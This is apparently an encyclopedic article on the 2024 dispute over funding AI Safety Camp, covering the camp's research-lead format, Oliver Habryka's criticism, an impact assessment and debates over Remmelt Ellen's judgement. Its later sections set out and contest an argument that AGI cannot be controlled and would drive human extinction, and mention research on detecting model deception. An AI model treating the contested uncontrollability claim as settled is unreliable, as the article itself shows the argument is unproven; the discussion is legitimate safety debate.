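# The dispute over funding AI Safety Camp: Oliver Habryka's criticism, the organisers' replies and what followed

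## AI Safety Camp and its funders before the dispute

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a yearly online programme in which small teams, mostly of newcomers, spend about three months on a project meant to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Participants work part-time alongside a degree or job. The first camp was in 2018. By December 2023, when the organisers published their case for funding a tenth edition, they counted eight completed editions, 74 teams and 251 participants.

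The organisers of AI Safety Camp were out of money. In January 2024 Oliver Habryka, a grant evaluator who had recommended four earlier grants to the camp, publicly explained why he had advised against another. The organisers and several former participants disagreed with him. The argument was partly about the quality of the camp's projects and partly about the judgement of Remmelt Ellen, one of the two people then running the camp.

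The other was Linda Linsefors, who has a doctorate in physics and initiated the first camp. Ellen had earlier co-founded the Dutch branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has supplied much of the funding for AI safety. In the comments under AI Safety Camp's *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen claimed to be "at best a co-founder" and gave Linsefors the credit. For the ninth edition, which ran from January to April 2024, they split the programme. Ellen took projects aimed at stopping or restricting AI development, under the label "do not build uncontrollable AI", and Linsefors took "everything else". Each could accept projects without the other's agreement. Linsefors said this was because they had different beliefs about AI risk. Linsefors later stepped back to an advisory role. According to AI Safety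 Camp's funding case for the eleventh edition, Robert Kralisch took on conceptual and technical research, while Ellen kept the stop and pause projects.

### From proposal to final presentation

An edition begins more than three months before any team meets. Prospective project leads for the 2026 camp had to apply by 28 September 2025, according to AI Safety Camp's invitation to project leads (2025). An organiser then helped each applicant improve the plan, mainly through comments on a document, and everyone who applied on time got at least one call. The organisers judged only the refined version, due on 19 October. They asked how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, whether a remote team could do it in three months, what harm it might cause (above all by making AI systems more capable), and whether the applicant had the skill and commitment to complete it.

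The camp listed accepted projects on its website on 25 October, and anyone could apply to join a team until 16 November. The project leads read the applications themselves and had until 21 December to choose. After an opening weekend on 10 and 11 January, the teams met weekly and planned their own working hours until 19 April. Final presentations were provisionally scheduled for the following weekend. Some teams continue afterwards, though the organisers advise against promising to do so at the start.

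The central role in the camp is the research lead, whom the organisers now call the project lead. In their 2023 call for the ninth edition, *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors and Ellen wrote that the lead suggests the topic, guides the work, tracks milestones and sets a new course when the research goes wrong, as they expected it to. A team coordinator arranges meetings and checks on tasks, and the lead can fill that role too. Team members had to work on the project for at least five hours a week. By 2026 the organisers required ten hours a week from leads.

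### Why the camp moved to research leads

Ellen described how the camp's format had changed in a comment under Charlie Steiner's *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an outside review by an independent alignment researcher. At the first camp, people who already knew the field proposed topics and formed teams around them. Later editions admitted people who had thought less about what to work on, and the organisers found a fitting mentor for only a few teams each time. From the sixth edition, mentors picked the research problems and participants applied to work on them. About three mentors of the 2022 virtual edition were a little negative about the experience and three others were somewhat to very positive. At least half the teams went in directions their mentors had not planned.

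Steiner had interviewed a sample of participants and mentors from before that change, and found that the participants valued mentorship surprisingly little. Most mentors lacked the time to steer a project, so they gave occasional advice and proofread the final report. Participants mostly learned about themselves. Steiner attributed 35 per cent of the camp's value to letting people test whether research suited them, 30 per cent to letting them show their ability to future employers and collaborators, and only 15 per cent to the research itself. These are one interviewer's rough weights, and people who chose to attend a programme and then agreed to talk about it probably rate it more favourably than average. Still, Ellen thought the weights fitted the first five editions.

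A camp might do better to stop looking for mentors if they were scarce and participants could do without them. By 2023 the organisers had adopted the research lead format, and fourteen teams formed that year, according to AI Safety Camp's summaries of the 2023 projects. Leads needed only a little research experience. One year of a PhD or a completed programme such as an earlier AISC was enough, so a participant in one edition could lead a team in the next. The organisers no longer had to compete with other programmes for established researchers' time, and instead looked for people who might later become established.

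The format also spared the organisers their most laborious task, reviewing applications from would-be team members. Reviewers had often struggled to tell whether an applicant suited a project requiring particular skills. Leads, who would spend three months working with the applicants they chose, could usually judge this better, so the organisers helped them write project-specific questions and hold their own interviews. Handing over this work allowed two people to run a much larger camp. The ninth edition had 130 participants across 26 projects, more than half as many participants as the first eight editions combined.

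The drawback was that each project now depended heavily on its lead. The lead, who might be a year into a doctorate, chose the question, wrote the plan, picked the team and decided what to do if the plan failed. "Your project is totally in your hands," Linsefors and Ellen told applicants, adding that the organisers were "just there at the start". Under the mentor format, someone with a record in the field had to propose or approve each idea. Under the new one, the main safeguard was the organisers' review of proposals, which was light for the ninth edition. They turned down a third of proposals in Ellen's stream and a fifth in Linsefors's. In the AI Safety Camp funding case, they listed "not being selective enough of projects" among the ways the programme could fail, and explained that as volunteers they had had to settle for good enough.

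Linsefors did not think the format required leads to be mentors. In the January 2024 comments, Linsefors argued that proposing and running one project is much easier than giving general guidance, and that the camp makes up for leads' inexperience by requiring a written plan and having them do the work alongside their teams. This is a fair answer about teaching but a weaker one about the choice of project, since the quality of a written plan depends on the judgement of the person who wrote it and the organiser who approved it.

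### The Long-Term Future Fund and Oliver Habryka

Three funders had given the camp a total of $600,000 by July 2022, according to figures on the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by wealth from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given $290,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from donors including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, had given $130,000. The remaining $180,000 came from EA Funds and equals the sum of four grants from one of its funds, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF).

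Habryka wrote the published reasons for all four. He was one of the LTFF's managers, who in spring 2021 consisted of three regular members, Asya Bergal, Adam Gleave and Habryka, and three guests. He also worked on LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, and he now runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates it. In 2019 the LTFF's managers made decisions through votes and discussion, and the manager most in favour of a grant usually wrote it up. Habryka was therefore the closest the camp had to an advocate inside the fund, though he was hesitant from the start.

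The first grant, in March 2019, was $25,000 for the third camp, which combined several weeks of online work with nine days together near Madrid. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, Habryka said he had heard broadly good things from past participants and saw few other opportunities for people like them in Europe. But with so few alternatives, he worried that the camp could become the main meeting place for European alignment research and do lasting damage if its quality was low. He also worried about personal conflict at a long residential event, and wanted to talk more with the organisers before renewing the grant.

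The conversation did not happen. The organisers applied again sooner than Habryka expected, and in August 2019 the fund gave $41,000 for the fourth camp. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report, Habryka wrote that he was more uncertain about this grant than any other he recommended in that round. He had seen little evidence of how the last two camps had gone and expected little of most work of this kind, though he stressed that he had no positive evidence of poor work here. His largest concern was mentorship. Every team at the second camp had produced something, but he could find no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on it. After approving the grant, he also discovered that some of the feedback he had relied on was about a different event. He said he would not fund another camp without investigating much further.

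Less than three months later, Habryka recommended a third grant, of $29,000, for a camp in Toronto. He wrote three sentences about it in his November 2019 report, saying that he had contacted more past participants, that their replies were "overall, quite positive", and that he had come to see programmes of this type as more important.

The fullest inquiry into the camp accompanied the largest grant, $85,000 in April 2021. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report that the fund was by then the camp's "most central and reliable funder", so the decision deserved extra time. He surveyed a subset of past participants and spoke to alumni who had gone on to promising work. Some reported very large benefits. None had noticed substantial harm, and everyone he reached thought the camp had been, at worst, slightly less useful than what they would otherwise have done. He had not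 changed his mind about mentorship, and as far as he could tell the camp had hardly improved. He was persuaded by the testimony and by the scarcity of similar programmes. In his view, the camp was not crowding out a better one, and cutting it would shrink a supply that was already too small.

These reasons were sensible in 2021 but did not commit him to much afterwards. The alumni were describing editions with earlier formats. Alternatives were scarce that year, but by December 2023 the organisers themselves listed competition from new programmes among their risks. The research lead format solved the mentor shortage by doing without established mentors, nearly the opposite of what Habryka had asked for since 2019. Steiner's interviews suggest that Habryka may have overrated what mentors contributed. Even so, the organisers had built their programme around a view of mentors that their most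 regular evaluator did not share.

Ellen wrote on Manifund, a website where projects raise money in public, that funding also affected the camps' quality. Ellen considers the third and fourth camps the weakest, and both ran on very little money. During the third, Ellen was burned out and the teams worked across the rooms of a Spanish hotel. The pandemic forced the fourth online at short notice. In 2021, the LTFF's $85,000 and $35,000 from a funder Ellen abbreviates as SFP eased the shortage of money. But the organisers could never count on the next grant, which Ellen argued made it hard to plan or to commit to the work full-time.

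### The shortage of 2023

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The people winding up a bankrupt company can sometimes demand back money that it paid out before it failed, including donations. The camp froze $255,000, nearly nine-tenths of what the Future Fund had given it, in case of such a claim, known as a clawback. In June 2023 that meant freezing a year of salary for three staff, and the operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen chose to run one more edition unpaid, with $99,000 left from SFF that they could spend only on stipends for participants. They had planned to pay about 60 people, at $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead, but more than twice that number joined.

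In December 2023 the organisers offered donors two example budgets for a tenth AI Safety Camp, and said they would run something in between if donations fell between the two.

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Software and similar costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Organisers' salaries, at $7,000 a month each | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
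| Stipends for participants | none | $185,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

With the cheaper version, the organisers would start the projects but couldn't support the teams continuously, and they wouldn't have time to evaluate the results or improve the next camp. This was a real loss for a format that already relied so heavily on its leads. The normal version paid for a third organiser and for support throughout, but most of the extra money was for stipends, which the organisers calculated for 40 leads and 125 team members. Those numbers were guesses about growth, and if they had been right, the camp would have cost about $1,900 per participant.

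The organisers also wrote that they had to ask the public for funding because there were fewer funders than before, and they had spent little time networking or making their views clear to those that remained. They added that the same man, whom they did not name, had evaluated them for both SFF and the LTFF in the latest round. He had been too busy, they wrote, and guessed that he was "not currently super interested" in most of the projects or in Ellen's stream. The following month, Habryka commented that he had recommended against funding the camp, and gave much the same two reasons at greater length.

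An evaluator at such a fund cannot veto an application, and another manager could in principle have taken this one up. In practice someone has to find the time to make the case, and at the LTFF that had always been Habryka. The funders were also connected. In 2019 a grantmaker at the Centre for Effective Altruism considered supporting the camp too, but agreed with Habryka to leave the grant to the LTFF. In 2021 the LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. Sharing work spares small funds from investigating the same applicant twice, but it also leaves the applicant with fewer independent judgements. Of the three funders that had supplied the $600,000, one was bankrupt, and Habryka's lack of enthusiasm now counted at the other two.

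## The January 2024 argument over project quality

On 24 January 2024, Linsefors and Ellen asked the public for money. Five donors had pledged $7,000 on Manifund, but the organisers would lose those pledges unless they found another $21,000. With that much, they said, they might run a minimal tenth edition, in which they would spend two and a half months getting the research leads started and then leave the leads to do the rest. The next day Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, put the chance that funders had a good reason for declining at more than 30 per cent and asked, "Has anyone written the case against?"

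Habryka answered in a comment on LessWrong, which another user copied to the EA Forum. He had evaluated the camp for the LTFF, mostly by looking at the research leads the organisers listed and the teams that resulted. He "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads", and he gave this opinion more weight because the camp seemed to be relying on its leads more than before. For a while he considered funding only the teams he liked, but they were a small fraction of the total, and he recommended against a grant.

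He still felt "pretty good" about the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp. But the leads seemed much worse to him than in past years, and he expected substantially less of camps after 2021 than of earlier ones.

Habryka did not name any projects, good or bad, or say how many he liked. An evaluator has no duty to publish more, and a public list of weak projects run by newcomers would have been unkind. But without these details, the organisers had little to respond to, and readers could not compare his judgement with their own.

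### The edition he assessed

Habryka thought he had assessed the eighth edition, the virtual camp of 2023, but he was probably thinking of the ninth, which the organisers prepared that year. The LTFF appears to have paid participants' stipends for the eighth edition, which would be odd if its evaluator had advised against the grant. The organisers' account also fits the ninth edition better, because the unnamed evaluator in AI Safety Camp's December 2023 funding case was unenthusiastic about Ellen's stream, which began with the ninth. Habryka may have looked at the camp more than once and confused the occasions.

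If it was the ninth, he was judging plans for projects that had hardly begun and had no results to go on. The organisers described an evaluator who was too busy and offered a guess, while Habryka described weighing up the leads and even a partial grant. Both accounts could be true of a quick review, but a quick review is weak evidence of a decline over several years. Habryka did not mention Ellen's stream in his January comment.

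### Past results under a new format

Habryka was not comfortable taking an "outside view" of the camp, which meant predicting how it would go from the results of earlier camps rather than from its own details. Past results are evidence about a new camp only to the extent that whatever produced them is still present. If alumni had done well because experienced people steered them towards good questions, their success would be weak evidence about teams whose leads were a year into a doctorate.

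Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, doubted that this was why they had done well. Bushnaq had attended the sixth edition in spring 2022 and had just given the camp €5,000. In the comments under the camp's appeal, Bushnaq recalled that only the 2022 camp had many established mentors, yet participants had praised the others too. This is a good point against Habryka, who had complained about the lack of mentors at camps he went on to fund. Compared with those camps, the research lead format took away less than it seems to, though a lead's poor choice of question could now affect everyone who joined.

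The old results therefore don't reliably predict the research that new teams would produce, but they are a better guide to what participants would gain. By Steiner's weights in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, most of the camp's value comes from those benefits to participants. Even a mediocre project can provide them, though presumably a bad one cannot.

Two alumni looked at the same projects and liked them more. Bushnaq had only glanced at them but thought they were no worse on average than those of 2022, and was surprised because established mentors had proposed the earlier ones. Peter Barnett, who took part in 2021, had serious worries about Ellen's stream but thought everything in Linsefors's stream was "good or fine". Neither claimed to have reviewed the list as a grantmaker would.

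Habryka was sometimes willing to fund research whose direction he disagreed with. In his part of Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023* (2023), an LTFF report, he explained a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. He disagreed "pretty strongly" with the direction of most of Turner's work, but counted the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Turner had done high-quality work within those directions and had shown him that he was at least partly wrong about one of them. Few of the camp's leads had a comparable body of work, so an evaluator had little to judge them by except their plans. But a funder who values being proved wrong has some reason to fund a cheap programme that tries many unpromising ideas.

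Money had also become scarcer. The LTFF raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, and Bergal and colleagues calculated that 28 per cent of its grants from earlier that year would not have met the new standard. So the camp could have lost its funding in 2023 without getting any worse. Habryka did not give the higher standard as his reason, but it gives outsiders reason to read less into the refusal. Bushnaq, who was unimpressed by the competence of AI safety funders in general, thought a refusal was weak evidence that a project was bad. A LessWrong commenter who had "made a different call on AISC" agreed, because so few funders were left.

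### The comparison with MATS

Kwa's own first argument against the camp was that it could not expect to attract the best people. MATS is a selective, full-time, in-person programme that pairs junior researchers with established mentors. Kwa wrote that it had improved steadily for two years and was now more prestigious than AI Safety Camp. Other strong candidates joined the Astra fellowship or went straight to residencies at AI companies. Kwa argued that the camp might therefore be wasting the time of those who guided its participants.

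Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were less talented on average and said that this was intentional. In her reply under the AI Safety Camp appeal, she argued that anyone who thought only programmes like MATS were worth running had to believe both that only top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. She was unsure about the first and called the second "kind of insane". Some people attended the camp and got into MATS later, so the camp evidently reached people whom MATS had not yet recognised. It also took people who could not leave a job. As for mentors' time, the leads were mostly people Kwa would never have heard of, who were glad to have extra help on their projects.

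Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave some support to her second point. In a comment on an assessment of the camp, Kidd said that MATS accepted about 15 per cent of applicants and that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. Steiner had guessed from the number of applications that the camp's target group had more than 2,000 people, enough for one exact copy of the camp or about four variations on it.

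Linsefors's argument has a gap, because a funder can accept that MATS turns away good people and still believe that the next $50,000 would do more there. To answer that funder, the camp's defenders had to compare costs. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research who took part in the camp in 2021–22, thought it had less total impact than MATS and produced weaker projects, but guessed that it was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean per participant. She put the camp's cost per participant at $600 to $3,000 and guessed $50,000 for MATS, which makes MATS 17 to 83 times as expensive. Barnett thought the camp worth funding even for someone who put 80 per cent weight on the view that only top talent matters.

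The camp's low cost is enough to justify funding it only if a camp participant is worth more than about a fiftieth as much as a MATS participant. Kwa thought research impact was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of it. If so, a programme that missed those few would be poor value at almost any price. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and pointed out that the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how well they would have done without it.

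### The case for accepting most projects

Linsefors described her policy as "lets try everything". She accepted a project if it had a reasonable plan, could reduce AI risk under some plausible and consistent set of assumptions, and was unlikely to do much harm. Her only strict requirement was that leads had thought about why their work might help, and she discussed this with each of them. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet thought of the solution to alignment, and that organisers who selected projects from above would prevent people from finding it. One participant in the previous camp had regretted joining, but Linsefors wrote that participants were adults and that the project plans gave them enough information to decide for themselves.

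People new to a field are badly placed to make that decision. Steiner had suspected that the organisers had mentors choose the topics in 2022 because some earlier teams had chosen badly and got into trouble. Chris Leong, who attended the 2020 camp and later led a project, raised the same worry in the comments under Ellen's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, a fundraising page that opened around the end of 2024. Leong was grateful to the camp but wanted it to filter projects more, so that newcomers would learn to ask whether their work could matter. Linsefors replied that the organisers already required every project to have a credible account of its impact.

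On the same page, Austin Chen of Manifund, who gave $1,000, asked whether donors were holding back because the camps had been "dropping in quality, as Oli claims". Linsefors did not want to dismiss Habryka's view, but stressed that it was one person's opinion and that people in AI safety are often unexcited by most of their colleagues' work. The camp had always supported a broad range of work, so she wondered why he had not objected earlier. She suggested that the new format might have led him to judge the projects more than the programme, that this list might happen to suit him less, or that the format might really have produced projects he found less exciting. She also noted that he had turned against funding the camp just as AI safety funding fell sharply.

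Her main argument was that openness explained both the few projects Habryka liked and the many he didn't. She expected other evaluators to reject most of the list too, but to keep different projects. That is plausible, and several evaluators could have tested it by scoring the same list separately. If they had picked different favourites, Habryka's low count would have been weak evidence against the projects. If they had agreed, the organisers could have dropped the weaker half with little loss.

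### Papers

Kwa also noted that only two of the papers the organisers credited to the camp dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one at a workshop. This seemed to Kwa a poor output for a programme with 52 participants in its last edition. Bushnaq replied that the list held only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly dropped. These figures work out to about one and a half papers a year up to 2021 and one a year afterwards, which is far too few to show a trend but does suggest that the camp never published much.

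The organisers had not been aiming for papers. Linsefors said most of the value was in what participants learned, and that alumni such as Hobbhahn had published a lot since. Ellen pointed to about 50 outputs, including forum posts, and added that much important AI safety research had never gone through peer review. But Ellen said it would be concerning if later editions led to fewer papers, grants and jobs than earlier ones.

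### The Arb Research assessment

The day before the appeal, the consultancy Arb Research published *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024), for which the organisers had paid it $10,000. Holton and Yagudin tried to estimate how many people had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. They surveyed participants from every edition and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. They also traced the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions, because people with strong opinions are more likely to reply to a survey.

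Of those 101 people, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting work from the camp itself. Holton and Yagudin then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9 per cent of the 101) whose careers had plausibly changed direction. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them along a path they were already on. From the publication data and the survey, Holton and Yagudin estimated with 70 per cent confidence that 5 to 10 per cent of participants become researchers because of the camp.

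The organisers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants, which gives a cost of $600 to $3,000 per participant. If one participant in twenty becomes a researcher, a funder pays for twenty places for each new researcher.

| Cost per participant | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $3,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

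Holton and Yagudin reached their headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 by pairing the cheap camp with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp with the high one. A better-funded camp may well convert more people, but they had no evidence of how many more. Without that pairing, the range is $6,000 to $60,000. They also calculated a minimum conversion rate of 1.6 per cent, assuming the camp had converted nobody who ignored the survey. At that rate, a new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

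Holton and Yagudin compared their result with the roughly $80,000 a year it cost to support an AI safety researcher on grants, and judged the camp good value. But a funder who helps create a researcher may then have to pay the $80,000 as well, and Kidd called the comparison a false equivalence for much the same reason. Kidd also thought they had missed a benefit, since several MATS alumni credited the camp with teaching them to lead research.

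It is harder to know what the alumni would have done without the camp. People apply because they are already interested in AI safety, and Steiner found that many had been thinking about alignment for one to three years. Removing experienced researchers from the 21 does not solve this problem, because someone with no research experience may already be determined to get some. A comparison with similar applicants whom the camp had rejected would have helped. Holton and Yagudin also did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, so they could not answer Kwa's point about heavy tails.

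Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, objected that the editions differed too much in format, leadership and participants to assess together. Holton replied that this was why they had traced careers only from three virtual camps. But all three came before the research lead format, so the assessment cannot show whether Habryka was right about the later camps.

Kwa also complained that the organisers had commissioned the assessment. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were both alumni of the camp, and Leech was among the survey respondents who called it pivotal. Holton, who had no such connection, carried out the investigation, but the organisers could comment on the report before publication. One LessWrong commenter argued that people very rarely criticise a paying client strongly in public, even when they expect no further work. Ellen had also worried about conflicts of interest,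 and advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt".

Linsefors offered two evaluations that the organisers had not paid for. One was by Steiner, who worked independently and never managed to speak to the organisers before publishing it. The other was a survey of AI alignment resources by the researcher Daniel Filan, in which, according to AI Safety Camp, the camp ranked highest for average usefulness. Both support the view that participants valued the camp, but neither assessed the projects that Habryka had disliked.

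### What later editions produced

Later grants allow a rough version of the test Ellen proposed. For the eleventh edition's fundraiser, Ellen listed $1.4 million that projects started at the camp had later received.

| Edition | Later grants | Projects receiving them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | 1 |
| 3 | $240,000 | 1 |
| 4 | $5,000 | 1 |
| 5 | $49,000 | 2 |
| 6 | $135,000 | 2 |
| 7 | $305,000 | 1 |
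| 8 | $594,000 | 1 |
| 9 | $20,000 | 2 |

Grant totals show no sign of a decline up to the eighth edition, which used research leads and attracted the most grant money. But all of that money went to one project, on policy for high-risk AI, which apparently became the AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, who works there, credited the camp with bringing forward a full-time career in the field by at least a year. The seventh edition's money also went to a single project, on the uncontrollability argument that Ellen defends. The ninth edition's low total is hard to interpret because less than a year had passed when Ellen drew up the list. Grants also reflect what funders like, which was part of the dispute.

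Some participants in the ninth edition changed course. Marcel Mir joined straight after a law degree, worked on a way for AI companies to disclose copyrighted training data, and was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Tristan Williams, who led a team, reported that two of its members had moved into AI safety work, but had "no idea" what those two would have done without the camp.

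For the tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025, the organisers received 405 applications for 32 projects. One team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in its internal processing, and submitted a paper to the AAAI conference. Another found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect deception about as well as a second model acting as judge. A team of more than twenty, studying how models handle numerical data, had only preliminary results. Abram Demski, an established alignment theorist, also led a project, lecturing most weeks and meeting each of the four team members individually. Two of them became co-authors on Demski's paper. This was close to the mentorship Habryka had wanted since 2019, but the format did not require project leads to provide it.

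## The argument over Remmelt Ellen's judgement

Kwa's case against the camp in January 2024 included a complaint about Ellen. Ellen kept sharing the writing of Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist who argues that no method can keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. Kwa was 90 per cent sure that this writing was "obvious crankery" and worried that Ellen could not tell such work from good research. Habryka did not mention Ellen in his own comment that month, but a year later he called Ellen the main reason he would not support the camp.

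### The uncontrollability argument

Ellen learned the argument from Landry, a mentor, and explained it in *The Control Problem* (2023). Ellen defines AGI as machinery that learns, maintains itself and makes its own replacement parts without help from people. It counts as safe only if it does not cause human extinction over the following decades or centuries.

Any control system repeatedly senses what is happening, models it, simulates what will follow, compares the result with its goal and corrects the difference. Ellen argues that every step misses something and that the omissions compound. The signals a controller can use are a tiny fraction of the physical effects passing between the machinery and its surroundings, and small errors can grow into large ones.

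In a January 2025 comment, Ellen argued that more intelligence also makes the problem worse. A more intelligent system needs more components, and the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of components. Ten components form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, not counting larger groups or interactions with the outside world. Ellen concluded that the system will always have more effects than it can detect, model and correct.

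Natural selection then works on the effects that escape control. Components become more common if their effects happen to help them last longer or get copied, whether or not anyone intended it. Ellen's shorter summary, *The convergent dynamic we missed*, describes this as feedback that no internal control loop could correct. Being more intelligent than whatever is spreading may not help. Ellen's analogy is toxoplasma, a parasite that makes rats approach the smell of cats, although a rat is far more capable than the parasite cells in its brain.

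The last step is that machines and people need different surroundings. People need something close to room temperature throughout their lives, while hardware tolerates a much wider range and making it requires extreme heat. Selection therefore favours whatever makes the Earth better for machines, until people can no longer live there. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts explaining the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

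Ellen argues that nobody could ever guarantee that the risk from AGI stays below an acceptable level, and thinks this alone is reason enough not to build it. Ellen also draws a stronger conclusion, that AGI would eventually make extinction certain. Neither conclusion follows just from the fact that control is incomplete, since a thermostat responds to almost nothing in a room and still keeps it warm. Ellen accepts this, and writes that the question is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Counting interactions cannot answer that question, because the count does not measure how many of the uncontrolled effects are dangerous or how fast they build up.

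### Whether a capable system could correct itself

Several commenters thought that a sufficiently capable AI could keep these effects in check. One, replying to *The Control Problem*, thought the theory described a plausible scenario but not a logically necessary one. This commenter argued that human societies sometimes resist dangerous incentives for generations, and that a superhuman system might resist them so reliably that nobody should expect a failure even on geological timescales. Another expected advanced AIs to be good at correcting errors, and would have left an aligned AI to align its successors.

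Ellen asked how this commenter knew that the correction would be sufficient. Ellen argued that even an AI with a perfectly stable goal could foresee only a tiny part of the side effects of its own machinery, which would keep changing as it learned new code and replaced worn-out parts with imperfect copies. Ellen also said that the burden of proof was on anyone who claimed that engineers could remove the risk of extinction. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to build AGI, but someone who claims that control is impossible has to prove that claim too.

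Kwa offered a more concrete test, semiconductor factories, in an exchange that began under *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post about a protest group. Kwa argued that failures in these factories do not accumulate until everyone there is dead, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. Ellen replied that factories also depend on people, who would refuse to work in one that harmed too many of its workers. Ellen argued that this pressure has kept industry fairly safe for humans, and that a machine economy that needed no workers would have only its built-in controls.

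This reply explains well why the safety of today's factories is weak evidence about AGI, but it leaves open whether the built-in controls would be enough, which Ellen also put as a question. Kwa pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, who has made a similar argument from natural selection, lists ways to counter the selection pressure, such as designing AIs' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation. If people can change which AIs succeed, Kwa did not see how anyone could be 99 per cent confident of extinction.

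Some readers became more sympathetic as they learned more about the theory. Ellen helped to edit a summary of it, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* The summary's author took no side, but had become less sceptical after finding that the core claim was not what it had first seemed.

### The attempt at a proof

In November 2024 Ellen invited applicants to the tenth camp to help put the argument into mathematics. The plan, *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* (2024), acknowledged that no theorem in mathematical notation yet existed. Landry had formalised the reasoning in computer programs and his own analytical language, but other researchers could not readily check this work. Anders Sandberg, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had spent about eight hours talking with Landry to understand the argument.

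The "hashiness" in the title refers to hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that a tiny change produces a completely different output. Sandberg proposed a toy model in which simple functions represent an AGI and the system that should keep it aligned. The functions vary in complexity and in how thoroughly they mix information. The aim is to find out when the alignment function can no longer keep the AGI function producing the desired output.

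Ellen expected at least one draft paper by April 2025. When the camp ended that month, the team had taken "a first, exploratory step", in the words of *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*. Its summary reports no proof. The team's question was whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in abrupt jumps as the system changes. If they grow only in proportion to the system, a larger system may be able to supply them. If they grow exponentially, Ellen has a much better case. Yet while the team was still working on this question, Ellen was telling critics that the gap between the effects and the control widens.

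Kwa read the research proposal and expected it to produce a respectable result of limited relevance, something like Rice's theorem. That theorem rules out a general procedure for deciding whether any given program will behave in a certain way, but engineers can still verify particular programs. Similarly, a proof that some AGIs are uncontrollable might not apply to one designed to be controllable.

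Ellen asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. Sandberg's interest is some evidence that the question deserves study. But Sandberg described uncontrollability as a thesis that needed a model to analyse it, which is far from endorsing it.

### The posts of Landry's writing

In January 2024, Kwa had relied mostly on other people's reactions to Landry. Readers had voted one of the posts down to a score of −46. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, had written that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". His full comment was milder, as he also said that he had read only lightly, acknowledged that the scientific community might have a blind spot, and suggested clearer explanations as the next step. He was reacting to the claim that it was "100% possible to know" that aligning AGI was "100% impossible".

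Kwa thought this mattered to the camp because many of its projects were conceptual. Researchers on such projects have few experiments they can use to find their mistakes. Some camp projects were also directly about Landry's ideas. Kwa added that this was not an attack on Ellen's character and that Ellen might have contributed a great deal to the camp's past success.

In the comments under AI Safety Camp's appeal, Ellen called Christiano's remark "somewhat hyperbolic" and asked people to judge the reasoning instead of relying on social proof. For anyone who wanted social proof, Ellen mentioned Sandberg's interest and a $170,000 grant from SFF. Ellen also admitted, "I should not have shared some of those linkposts", because they were unpolished and did not guide readers through the reasoning. Ellen told Barnett that each post had needed far more vetting, and that one-to-one calls had since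 worked better for explaining the ideas. Ellen thus admitted faults in how the ideas were presented, but did not concede Kwa's doubt about whether Ellen could recognise a bad argument.

Bushnaq and Linsefors thought the camp could do well regardless. Bushnaq wrote that Ellen had also posted "cranky technical stuff" during the 2022 camp, and that the programme was "still fantastic". Linsefors said she was still trying to understand exactly why Ellen considered alignment impossible, but that this was not very important for the camp, where most projects were in her stream. One reader who had found Kwa's criticism helpful came to think it mattered less for that reason. This defence was weaker a year later, when Linsefors was about to stop organising.

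### Habryka's comments of January 2025

Ellen asked for donations again on 21 January 2025, in *We don't want to post again*. In the LessWrong comments, a former participant refused to support the camp because of Ellen's campaigns against AI art and for stopping AI.

Habryka disagreed about the goal, and thought "stop AI" was "pretty reasonable and good". But he agreed that Ellen "seems kind of like he has gone off the deep end", and called this "really the primary reason" he was not supporting the camp. Otherwise he would have considered filling the funding gap himself. His best guess was that ending the camp would be "marginally good", and he hoped someone else would take up similar work.

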